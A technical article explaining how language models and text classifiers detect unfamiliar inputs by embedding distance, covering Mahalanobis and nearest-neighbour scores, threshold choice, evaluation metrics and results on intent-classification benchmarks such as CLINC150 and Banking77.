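# Detecting unfamiliar prompts by embedding distance in language models and text classifiers

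## Hidden states, distances and abstention

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input is unlike the examples a machine-learning system was built on, so that the system can decline to answer instead of guessing. One family of methods for language models and text classifiers does this by measuring distances between texts. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and similar texts tend to get vectors that lie close together. An engineer can therefore store the vectors of a set of known examples (the reference set), measure how far a new text's vector lies from them, and treat a large distance as a warning. Texts that resemble the reference set are called familiar, or in-distribution, and the rest are called unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution.

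Detecting unfamiliar inputs matters because a classifier must assign one of its labels to every input, however unfamiliar. Software that sorts customer emails into "billing", "delivery" and "returns" will also give one of those labels to a poem or a letter in Finnish, and may assign that label a high probability. Models that write free text have a similar problem, since they produce fluent text whatever the input.

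### From text to a single vector

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, which is the same for "bank" whether it appears next to "river" or "loan". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, so after a few layers the vectors for the two uses of "bank" are different. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer.

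A transformer produces many hidden states, even for a short sentence. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, used the standard-size versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each of which has twelve layers plus an initial embedding layer, so a twenty-token sentence yields 260 vectors. A transformer's vectors are the same size at every layer (768 numbers in these models), so one distance formula fits every layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) and similar work treat the layer as a separate choice. The 2023 paper breaks any detector of this kind into a layer, a score and a threshold.

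The model produces one vector per token, but measuring the distance between texts requires one vector per text. Reducing the token vectors to one is called pooling, and the result is the text's embedding. BERT-style models put a special marker in front of every text, and Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, use that marker's vector just before the output layer. Other methods average the vectors of all tokens or take the last token's vector. The last token suits models that process text from left to right, because only the last position has information from the whole text.

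Models of this sort first learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text, by predicting missing or upcoming words. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on labelled examples of one task. For a classifier, the engineer adds an output layer with a weight vector $w_c$ and a number $b_c$ for each class $c$, and training adjusts these along with the rest of the network. The output layer turns an embedding $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

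$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'}^\top z + b_{c'})}$$

Fine-tuning rearranges the embedding space. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort user requests into 150 classes. Requests then lay very close to the centre of their class (an average cosine of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction), while the class centres were on average at right angles to one another (a cosine of 0). Researchers use distance scores in the hope that unfamiliar text lands in the large empty space between these clusters.

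### Mahalanobis distance

Embeddings spread out much more in some directions than in others, so a step of a given size is a stronger sign of unfamiliarity along a direction where the reference set hardly varies than along one where it varies widely. The obvious first measure to try, straight-line distance from the mean of the reference embeddings, weights all directions equally.

In a two-dimensional reference set with mean (0, 0), variance 4 along the first axis and variance 0.25 along the second, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie 2 units from the mean. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so (2, 0) is one standard deviation out, where there are many reference examples, and (0, 2) is four standard deviations out, where there are almost none. Mahalanobis distance, which goes back to a 1936 paper by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, accounts for this difference in spread. Here it divides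 the squared distance along each axis by the variance along that axis, which gives squared distances of 4/4 = 1 for (2, 0) and 4/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2).

In general the axes don't line up so neatly, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how the reference embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$ vary in all directions at once:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top, \qquad d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

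Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the same quantity in a form that matches the worked example. They rotate the space so that its axes are the directions along which the reference set varies independently. Then $d^2 = \sum_j y_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $y_j$ is the new point's offset from the mean along axis $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the reference set's variance along that axis.

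This is a statement about probability in disguise. Suppose the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, in $D$ dimensions. Taking the logarithm of its density and flipping the sign gives

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^2(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Only the first term depends on the new text, so sorting texts by squared Mahalanobis distance is the same as sorting them by how improbable they are under a Gaussian fitted to the reference set. Li and colleagues rely on this equivalence. In the example, the squared distances are 1 for (2, 0) and 16 for (0, 2), so (2, 0) is about 1,800 times as probable as (0, 2) ($e^{(16-1)/2} \approx 1{,}800$).

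A classifier's reference set has labels, and one bell curve over all the classes is a crude fit. The version most papers mean by "Mahalanobis distance" comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Each class $c$, with $n_c$ examples, gets its own mean, all classes share one covariance matrix, and the score is the distance to the closest class:

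$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad d^2(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

An email about billing only has to be near the billing examples. How far it is from the returns doesn't matter.

Sharing the covariance matrix has two benefits. First, the term $\log|\Sigma|$ is the same for all classes, so the closest class is also the one whose Gaussian gives the point the highest density. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation* writes the formula with a separate matrix per class, in which case the closest class may not have the highest density. Second, sharing the matrix connects the score to the softmax. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, with $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. Lee and colleagues took this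 as a reason to think that the features of a trained classifier might be Gaussian, but class probabilities of the softmax form do not imply Gaussian classes.

The same derivation shows that softmax probabilities omit most of the information about how far a point is from all the classes, because the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is identical for every class and cancels. For example, suppose two equally common classes are centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with variance 1 in each direction. The probability of the right-hand class is 88% at its centre and still 88% at (1, 10), although the squared distance to the nearest class centre has risen from 0 to 100.

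The single-mean version needs no labels, so it suits models that write text and have no classes. It can also perform as well as the class-wise version, as it did in an image test by Kamoi and Kobayashi. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) describes a later variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a broad background set.

All versions need enough examples to estimate $\Sigma$. At 768 dimensions the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and its estimate has no inverse with fewer than 769 reference embeddings. Zhou and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which exists even then. Li and colleagues, who fitted their Gaussian to single tokens rather than whole texts, found that accuracy levelled off at around 1,000 sentences, or about 15,000 token vectors.

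### Nearest neighbours and cosines

Are embeddings Gaussian, though? Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard test of normality on the features of an image classifier, and every class failed it. Their alternative drops the bell curve and asks how far away the k-th closest reference example is. Each embedding first gets rescaled to length 1, which they found to be one of the keys to making the method work, and then

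$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest reference embedding. Using the 50th or 200th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less dependent on a single odd example. The price is that the system has to store every reference embedding and search through them, although modern search libraries do this in milliseconds.

Sun and colleagues compared the scores on one classifier of small photographs, using five sets of unfamiliar images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and Mahalanobis distance accepted 38%. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets, in one case accepting 6% against 25% for the nearest-neighbour score, but it was much worse on the other two, where it accepted 68% and 84%. The two scores seem to have different weaknesses,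 which is a reason to be wary of any ranking based on a handful of datasets.

Cosine distance looks only at direction. Zhou and colleagues take the largest cosine between the new embedding and any reference embedding and flip the sign, so that a high score means unfamiliar:

$$s(z) = -\max_i \frac{z^\top z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}$$

For vectors of length 1, squared straight-line distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so this score ranks texts in exactly the same order as the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. Both scores ignore vector length. If (2, 0) is in the reference set, then (20, 0) gets a cosine of 1, although its squared Mahalanobis distance in the earlier example is 100.

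### Thresholds and report cards

To turn a distance into a decision, a detector needs a threshold, and it rejects any input whose score is at or above it. The threshold is usually chosen using only familiar examples, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a typical method for the nearest-neighbour score, which is to choose an acceptable false alarm rate, say 5%, score each reference example, and set the threshold so that 5% of the scores lie beyond it. With 10,000 examples, the threshold is the 9,500th-lowest score. For Mahalanobis distance, it is safer to use examples held back from the fitting, because the examples used to estimate $\Sigma$ have slightly smaller distances than new ones would.

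Setting a detector's false-alarm rate fixes how often it refuses familiar inputs, but not how many unfamiliar ones it catches. Even a detector with good error rates can refuse mostly familiar inputs if unfamiliar ones are rare. Suppose 1 input in 100 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of those at a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 495, so about 85% of its refusals are mistakes.

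Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. If three familiar texts score 1, 2 and 3 and two unfamiliar ones score 2.5 and 4, the unfamiliar text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), who helped make AUROC standard, warned in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that it is not ideal when one group is far rarer than the other. The 495 wrong refusals above are an example of this problem.

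FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the single threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on which class is positive. Sun and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. If unfamiliar inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs refused at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

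An FPR95 is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which class is treated as positive, because that choice can change which method does better. Podolskiy and colleagues report FPR95 both ways, and the better method changes for one of their models, a convolutional network on the 150 kinds of request. With unfamiliar requests as the positive class, Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 16.4%, against 26.4% for the classifier's own confidence. With familiar requests as the positive class, Mahalanobis distance does slightly worse, at 27.8% against 24.4%.

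### Unfamiliar is one thing, wrong is another

A refusal can serve two purposes, which Hendrycks and Gimpel treated as separate tasks. One is detecting inputs that come from somewhere other than the training examples, and the other is detecting when the model's output will be wrong.

*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) defines which inputs a model should refuse under two different aims. When the aim is to catch errors, every input has a correct label among the known classes, and the model should refuse the inputs it gets wrong. When the aim is to catch unfamiliar inputs, it should refuse those from classes it was never trained on. A classifier of film reviews can mislabel a sarcastic film review that is entirely familiar, and may well label an unfamiliar toaster review correctly.

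How much detecting unfamiliar inputs overlaps with detecting errors depends on the kind of unfamiliarity. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class or topic missing from the reference set. A classifier's answer will be wrong because the correct class isn't among its options, so catching the unfamiliar input also catches the error. Under background shift, only the style or source changes and the classes still apply. Zhou and colleagues exclude such inputs from their definition of out-of-distribution because the model can classify them and so may as well accept them.

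Abstaining to avoid errors is called selective prediction, or selective generation when the output is free text. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) describes it as a pair of functions, one that answers and one that decides whether to give the answer. The second function is judged by whether accuracy rises on the remaining inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 emails right and refuses the 200 with the highest scores. If 70 of the 100 errors are among those 200, accuracy on the other 800 rises to 96%. If the score is unrelated to errors, the refusals remove only about 20 of them and accuracy stays at 90%, even if the score is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs such as poems.

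Some evidence suggests that Mahalanobis distance relies on information a classifier barely uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi took an image classifier with 512-dimensional features and separated the nine directions with the most variance from the other 503. The top nine were enough to classify as accurately as all 512 (94.1%), while the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But distance over the 503 detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.94, matching the full score, compared with 0.88 for the top nine. This evidence is limited because it comes from one classifier and one set of unfamiliar images. It is consistent, though, with *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021), which found that a Mahalanobis detector can flag images the network classifies correctly, and that the method worked well only for plainly irrelevant inputs.

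Researchers mostly haven't merged the two tasks, although a deployed system faces both in the same stream of inputs. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), the two are still evaluated largely independently under the usual metrics.

### Before 2019

The baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the classifier's softmax confidence instead of distances. It flags an input when this confidence, the probability the classifier gives its top class, is low. This adds almost no computation because the classifier already produces that probability.

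Softmax confidence is unreliable as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Their classifier of film reviews was on average 74% confident in its wrong answers. Confidence can still be used for detection because it tends to be lower on misclassified and unfamiliar inputs than on correctly classified ones, and a detector only needs to rank inputs.

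Their results on text already show that confidence can be better at detecting errors than unfamiliar text, or the reverse. For the film-review classifier, confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 and unfamiliar reviews with 0.94. Those unfamiliar reviews were of products, or by professional critics, so "positive" and "negative" still applied to them. For a classifier of newsgroup posts that learned 15 topics, the AUROC was 0.89 for errors and 0.75 for posts on five topics left out of training. A system that labels parts of speech in newspaper text was 93% confident on weblogs, and its confidence separated them from newspaper text with an AUROC of just 0.61. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls the baseline "nontrivial to surpass".

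Later methods outperformed softmax confidence, at least for images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which softens the softmax and slightly alters the input to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. A year later, Lee and colleagues introduced a method based on class-wise Mahalanobis distance. In one of their tests, a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had to detect photographs of house numbers. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90, ODIN 0.97 and the full Mahalanobis method 0.99.

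The plain distance on the final features scored 0.94, ahead of softmax confidence and behind ODIN. The full method's further gain came from nudging each image slightly towards its nearest class before measuring, and from combining distances from several layers. Both additions have settings to tune, and the headline figures come from tuning on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, with the unfamiliar ones of the same kind as those in the test. Without such unfamiliar images to tune on, the gains could shrink a lot. For a network trained on 100 classes, again with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, tuning on artificially distorted familiar images instead cut the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.84, which was still better than softmax confidence (0.80) and ODIN (0.72).

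The nudging doesn't work for text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. That leaves the plain distance, with or without extra layers. Lee and colleagues had tried it only on images. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues still described the whole problem as overlooked in language processing, with most earlier methods needing unfamiliar text to train on.

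## From 2019: rejecting requests a dialogue system was not built for

Researchers first seriously tested distance scores on text in chatbots and voice assistants. These systems support a fixed list of actions, such as moving money between accounts, and each action corresponds to an intent. An intent classifier assigns every request to one of these intents. Users rarely know the list, so some will ask a personal-finance bot about the weather, and the classifier will pick a banking intent. Researchers call these unfamiliar inputs out-of-scope requests.

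### CLINC150

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark now known as CLINC150, which most later work uses. Paid crowd workers wrote its requests as if to an assistant. Of these, 22,500 belong to 150 intents across ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking, and each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Another 1,200 requests fit none of the intents, and 1,000 of those are for testing.

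The dataset was hard because Larson and colleagues used the same crowd workers and the same kinds of task to collect both in-scope and out-of-scope requests. Earlier tests took out-of-scope requests from other datasets or from classes left out of training, so they often differed a lot from the familiar text. Some of the new dataset's out-of-scope requests were workers' mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none. The out-of-scope requests include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". They were also difficult to collect, since only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote to be out of scope really were.

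BERT, the best classifier in the study, put 96.9% of in-scope test requests in the right intent. With "out of scope" added as a 151st class with 100 training examples, it caught only 40% of the out-of-scope requests. A threshold on softmax confidence raised that to 52%.

Part of the problem was the choice of threshold. Larson and colleagues chose the one with the best validation score over all intents, counting "out of scope" as one intent, so missing half of the out-of-scope requests lowered the validation score only slightly. A detection score that ranks requests well can still look weak at a threshold chosen this way.

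### Mahalanobis distance on three datasets

Podolskiy and colleagues ran the comparison that made Mahalanobis distance a standard choice for intent data. They trained none of the methods on out-of-scope requests. Besides CLINC150, they used ROSTD, which has about 30,000 training requests in 12 intents and 3,000 out-of-scope test requests, mostly subjective, vague or emotional remarks. The third dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents and no out-of-scope requests, so they repeatedly left some of the intents (about a quarter of the data) out of training and treated those as out of scope.

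The encoders ranged from bag-of-words, which counts words, through two older neural networks (a convolutional network and an LSTM) to BERT, RoBERTa and smaller distilled versions of both. For each trained network, the experiments compared softmax confidence with class-wise Mahalanobis distance. They also included the previous best method for dialogue data, a likelihood ratio. This method uses two language models, one trained on the in-scope requests and one on a noisy copy of them, and flags a request when the first model assigns it a probability hardly higher than the second does. The comparison is meant to cancel out whatever makes any sentence improbable, such as rare words.

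The AUROC figures, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

| Method | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words, softmax confidence | 0.915 | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.914 | 0.977 | 0.835 |
| Convolutional network, softmax confidence | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.937 |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.871 |
| RoBERTa, softmax confidence | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.953 |
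| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.976 |

Changing the encoder from the convolutional network to RoBERTa improves results on CLINC150 more than changing the score from confidence to distance. On SNIPS, the convolutional network does worse with distance than with confidence, so distance needs a good embedding space.

The gain from distance is easier to see when the threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests. On CLINC150, RoBERTa's softmax confidence then wrongly rejects 11.6% of in-scope requests, and Mahalanobis distance wrongly rejects 6.8%. That gap is much larger than the variation between runs. On SNIPS the figures are 25.5% and 12.3%, but they vary so much with the choice of hidden intents (standard deviations of 22 and 10 points) that the comparison is weak evidence.

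### Why distance works here, and where it fails

The tight, mutually perpendicular clusters that fine-tuning gave RoBERTa probably explain the result. The cluster centres are also nearly equal in length, with a spread of just over 1%, so they lie close to a sphere. The 150 clusters occupy roughly 150 of the several hundred available directions. Out-of-scope requests often deviate along the remaining directions, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies these deviations because in-scope requests hardly vary there.

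Podolskiy and colleagues split each request's distance into contributions from each direction, sorted by how much the in-scope requests vary along it. For fine-tuned RoBERTa, the contributions beyond the 150th were larger for out-of-scope requests. This pattern didn't appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or in the convolutional network, whose class centres were less well separated (an average cosine of 0.35 instead of 0). Straight-line distance did far worse than every variant of Mahalanobis distance they tried. These results don't show whether fine-tuning helps as much on other kinds of text.

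The distance score held up with distilled models, although softmax confidence got worse. The single-mean version performed about as well as the class-wise version, and its performance dropped less with less training data.

Most of the detector's mistakes are on requests close in meaning to something in scope. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as in scope. It also mistook a question about an actress's age for the intent that asks how old the assistant is. Such mistakes are expected from a distance score because the embeddings encode what a request is about, and reading and sending messages are about the same thing. Some of the worst errors, though, come from wrong labels in the benchmark. One request for today's weather forecast is labeled out of scope even though CLINC150 has a weather intent.

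### False alarms when out-of-scope requests are rare

When few requests are out of scope, most rejections are mistaken even at a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are out of scope. At that threshold, the detector catches 190 of them but also rejects about 666 of the other 9,800, which the system could have handled, so 78% of its 856 rejections are wrong. Softmax confidence would wrongly reject about 1,137 requests while catching the same number of out-of-scope ones.

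The same detector would look much better on CLINC150's own test set, because 1,000 of the 5,500 requests there are out of scope. It would correctly reject 950 requests and wrongly reject 306, so about three in four rejections would be right. For even half of the rejections to be right in the 10,000-request example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.9% without the detector missing any more out-of-scope requests.

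Larson and colleagues argue that wrongly rejecting a request does less harm than wrongly accepting one, because the fallback reply just invites the user to try again, while a wrong acceptance gives a completely wrong response. That seems right for a bot that can move money. But users whose ordinary requests fail one time in fifteen will notice, so a practical system might do better to ask a clarifying question than to refuse.

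### Training the space for distance

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model only to score the right intent above the others, without requiring empty space between intents. Podolskiy and colleagues found that RoBERTa produces a good deal of this space anyway. From 2019 onwards, researchers developed a series of methods to create it deliberately.

The first was Lin and Xu's margin loss, from 2019. Let $\cos\theta_c$ be the cosine between a request's embedding and the weight vector of intent $c$. For a request whose correct intent is $y$, the loss is

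$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{c \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_c}}$$

where $s$ is a scale factor and $m$ is the margin. Take a request with a cosine of 0.7 to the right intent and 0.5 to the nearest wrong one. Without a margin it's already on the correct side. With $m = 0.35$ the loss treats the 0.7 as 0.35, which is lower than 0.5, and so training keeps pulling the request towards its own intent and away from the other.

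Lin and Xu scored each new request at test time with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. If a request lies about 0.6 from its nearest neighbours while they lie about 0.2 from theirs, the factor is roughly 3, a strong sign that the request doesn't belong to any known intent. A factor near 1 means its surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. Unlike a single distance threshold, this score adapts to how tightly each intent's examples cluster.

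The margin may add less than it appears to. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, compared it with an ordinary softmax loss, using the same local outlier factor for both, on four datasets with three proportions of known intents. The ordinary loss gave higher overall accuracy in nine of the twelve settings.

Contrastive training works on pairs of requests instead. It pulls together embeddings of requests with the same intent and pushes apart the rest. For a request $i$ in a batch, with embeddings of length 1, a standard form of the loss is

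$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}$$

$P_i$ is the set of other requests in the batch with the same intent, and $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in cosine similarity. Suppose the batch holds one other request with the same intent, at cosine 0.9, and one with a different intent, at cosine 0.8, with $\tau = 0.1$. The fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Lowering the second cosine to 0.5 raises the fraction to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02.

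The nearest-neighbour version, KNN-CL, changes only the set $P_i$, which now contains the $k$ closest requests with the same intent instead of all of them. People can ask for a money transfer in quite different ways, and this version doesn't force all the phrasings into one cluster. A later method, UniNL, trains the same way and also scores new requests by their nearest neighbours, so training and testing use the same notion of closeness.

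Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, compared these methods on CLINC150 and on Banking77, a set of 13,083 bank customer questions sorted into 77 intents. They trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and treated the rest as out of scope. In all six settings, KNN-CL rejected more out-of-scope requests than plain contrastive training did, by as much as 20 points. But it was sometimes less accurate on familiar requests, scoring 85% against 91% when a quarter of CLINC150's intents were known.

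Adaptive decision boundaries, a 2021 method known as ADB, give every intent its own threshold. After fine-tuning, the method computes the centre $\mu_c$ of each intent and then learns a radius $\Delta_c$ around it. Training requests that fall outside the ball push the radius outwards, and those inside pull it inwards, so that the ball covers the intent without taking in much empty space. A new request goes to the nearest centre, and the system accepts it only if

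$$\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert \le \Delta_c$$

Suppose requests for travel suggestions lie up to a distance of 5 from their centre, and balance enquiries lie only up to 2 from theirs. A shared threshold of 5 would accept an odd request at distance 4 from the balance centre, whereas a separate radius of 2 for balance enquiries would reject it.

Zhan and colleagues instead trained the classifier with an additional "out of scope" class, which they filled with two kinds of artificial outlier. Some were sentences from unrelated public datasets. Others were mixtures of the embeddings of two requests with different intents, $\theta z_i + (1-\theta) z_j$, with $\theta$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. If two intent centres are at right angles and equally long, the point halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, much less than the 0.96 typical of real in-scope requests in RoBERTa's space. The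 mixtures were much more useful than the unrelated sentences. With a quarter of the intents known, overall accuracy on CLINC150 rose to 88%, from 77% for the best earlier method in their comparison. With three-quarters known, the gain was only two percentage points.

### Out-of-scope requests from the same domain

Most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are about subjects that none of its intents cover, but a bank's chatbot will more often face banking questions that nobody planned for. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) ran experiments on single CLINC150 domains, with 15 intents each, but kept the same general out-of-scope requests, so narrowing the system was not enough to test this. Hiding some of Banking77's intents during training is a harder test, because the detector might have to reject a question about a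 cancelled top-up while accepting one about top-up charges.

Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, measured an AUROC of 0.98 for a nearest-neighbour score on CLINC150, but only 0.92 to 0.93 on Banking77. Their own method, NNK-Means, did about as well on both datasets. It replaces the stored reference embeddings with a smaller set of cluster centres, tries to rebuild each new embedding as a weighted mix of a few nearby centres, and uses the rebuilding error as the score. The method needs up to 87% less storage and runs up to 11 times faster, which matters more in practice than the fraction of a point it gains.

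Many papers report this test as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the out-of-scope class. This score is easy to misread because it depends on the share of out-of-scope requests in the test set. With a quarter of Banking77's intents known, the test set has 760 in-scope requests and 2,320 out-of-scope ones, so a system that rejects everything gets an F1 of 0.86. With three-quarters known, those counts are reversed and the same system gets 0.40. Wang and colleagues report F1 values for UniNL of 0.93 and 0.73 in these two settings. Most of that fall could come from the changing mix. The nearest-neighbour AUROC that Gulati and colleagues measured doesn't depend on the mix, and it falls only from 0.93 to 0.92.

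*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest recent comparison. Its method passes each request through two frozen sentence encoders, one general and one trained on unlabelled text like the target data. A small network with about 1.6 million trainable parameters then classifies the combined embeddings into the known intents plus an out-of-scope class. Like the method of Zhan and colleagues, it trains on mixed embeddings and on unrelated sentences. It also rejects any request whose top probability is below 0.7. DROID is not a distance method, but it depends on well-spaced embeddings as much as distance methods do.

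The F1 scores below are for the out-of-scope class, averaged over the three proportions of known intents. StackOverflow is a set of 20,000 short technical texts in 20 classes.

| Method | CLINC150 | Banking77 | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ADB with distance-aware features | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| ADB | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| KNN-CL | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Margin loss, local outlier factor | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
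| Mahalanobis distances from all layers, one-class classifier | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

ADB performs consistently well across datasets, while KNN-CL and the margin loss do reasonably well on CLINC150 but far worse on StackOverflow. The low placing of the Mahalanobis method probably doesn't contradict Podolskiy and colleagues, because the method passes its distances to a second classifier that sets its own cut-off, and a badly placed cut-off lowers F1 however good the ranking is.

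DROID's lead deserves some caution. Its Banking77 test included all 1,200 out-of-scope requests from CLINC150, so at the smallest setting about a third of the requests it had to reject were not the hard, same-domain kind. The paper states that the threshold was set on in-scope data alone, yet the validation set also contained 221 unrelated sentences. The softmax-confidence results for CLINC150 and StackOverflow are identical to two decimals in every column, which must be a copying error. Much of DROID's performance also seems to come from its encoder. On Banking77 with a quarter of the intents known, replacing the encoder adapted to CLINC150 text with a generic one cut the F1 on known intents from 0.91 to 0.66.

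Comparisons between papers are also shaky because the papers test on different numbers of out-of-scope requests. *DROID* and its earlier conference version, *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024), test on all 1,200 of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests because neither trains on them. Podolskiy and colleagues tested on 1,000.

### Asking a language model for "none of these"

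A large language model can reject unsupported requests with no training and no threshold. The prompt lists the supported intents and asks for either one of them or the word "unknown". Wang and colleagues tested this with the March 2023 GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. With three-quarters of the intents known, it rejected 33% of the out-of-scope requests on CLINC150 and 16% on Banking77, compared with 92% and 85% for KNN-CL. ChatGPT was also worse at sorting the familiar requests, which is less surprising because it was given only the names of the intents, while KNN-CL had trained on thousands of labelled examples.

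ChatGPT did worse as the list of intents in its prompt grew. With five intents and five examples of each, its overall accuracy was 89%, slightly ahead of UniNL at 88%. With 40 intents, it fell to 69% and rejected only a third of the out-of-scope requests, while UniNL stayed at 84% overall. When the prompt listed all 150 CLINC150 intents, about 8.5% of ChatGPT's answers were intents it had made up. In a test with 20 intents, GPT-4 did much better than ChatGPT on familiar requests (88% against 75%) but practically the same on out-of-scope ones, rejecting about half.

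Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, found the same weakness on requests from real shopping assistants and chatbots. Seven models from the Claude and Mistral families caught between 25% and 64% of out-of-scope requests on average over six datasets. In a controlled experiment, longer intent lists and broader intents both hurt the models' detection more than they hurt a small fine-tuned encoder's. Designers can't easily avoid both problems, because broad intents are a natural way to keep the list short.

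Their remedy uses distance again. The prompt leaves out the "unknown" option, and the model picks the best intent from the list. The system then computes the average cosine similarity between the last prompt token's hidden state and the hidden states of that intent's training examples. If the average is low, the system treats the request as out of scope. Because the model has already chosen one intent, the distance is only used to decide whether the request belongs to it.

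With Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the share of out-of-scope requests caught on three public datasets of real chatbot traffic rose from 47% to 72%, from 38% to 78% and from 21% to 95%. Accuracy on in-scope requests fell on all three, most on the third, from 69% to 41%. A different threshold would recover some of that accuracy but catch fewer out-of-scope requests. Most requests in the third dataset are out of scope, which favors a detector that rejects requests readily.

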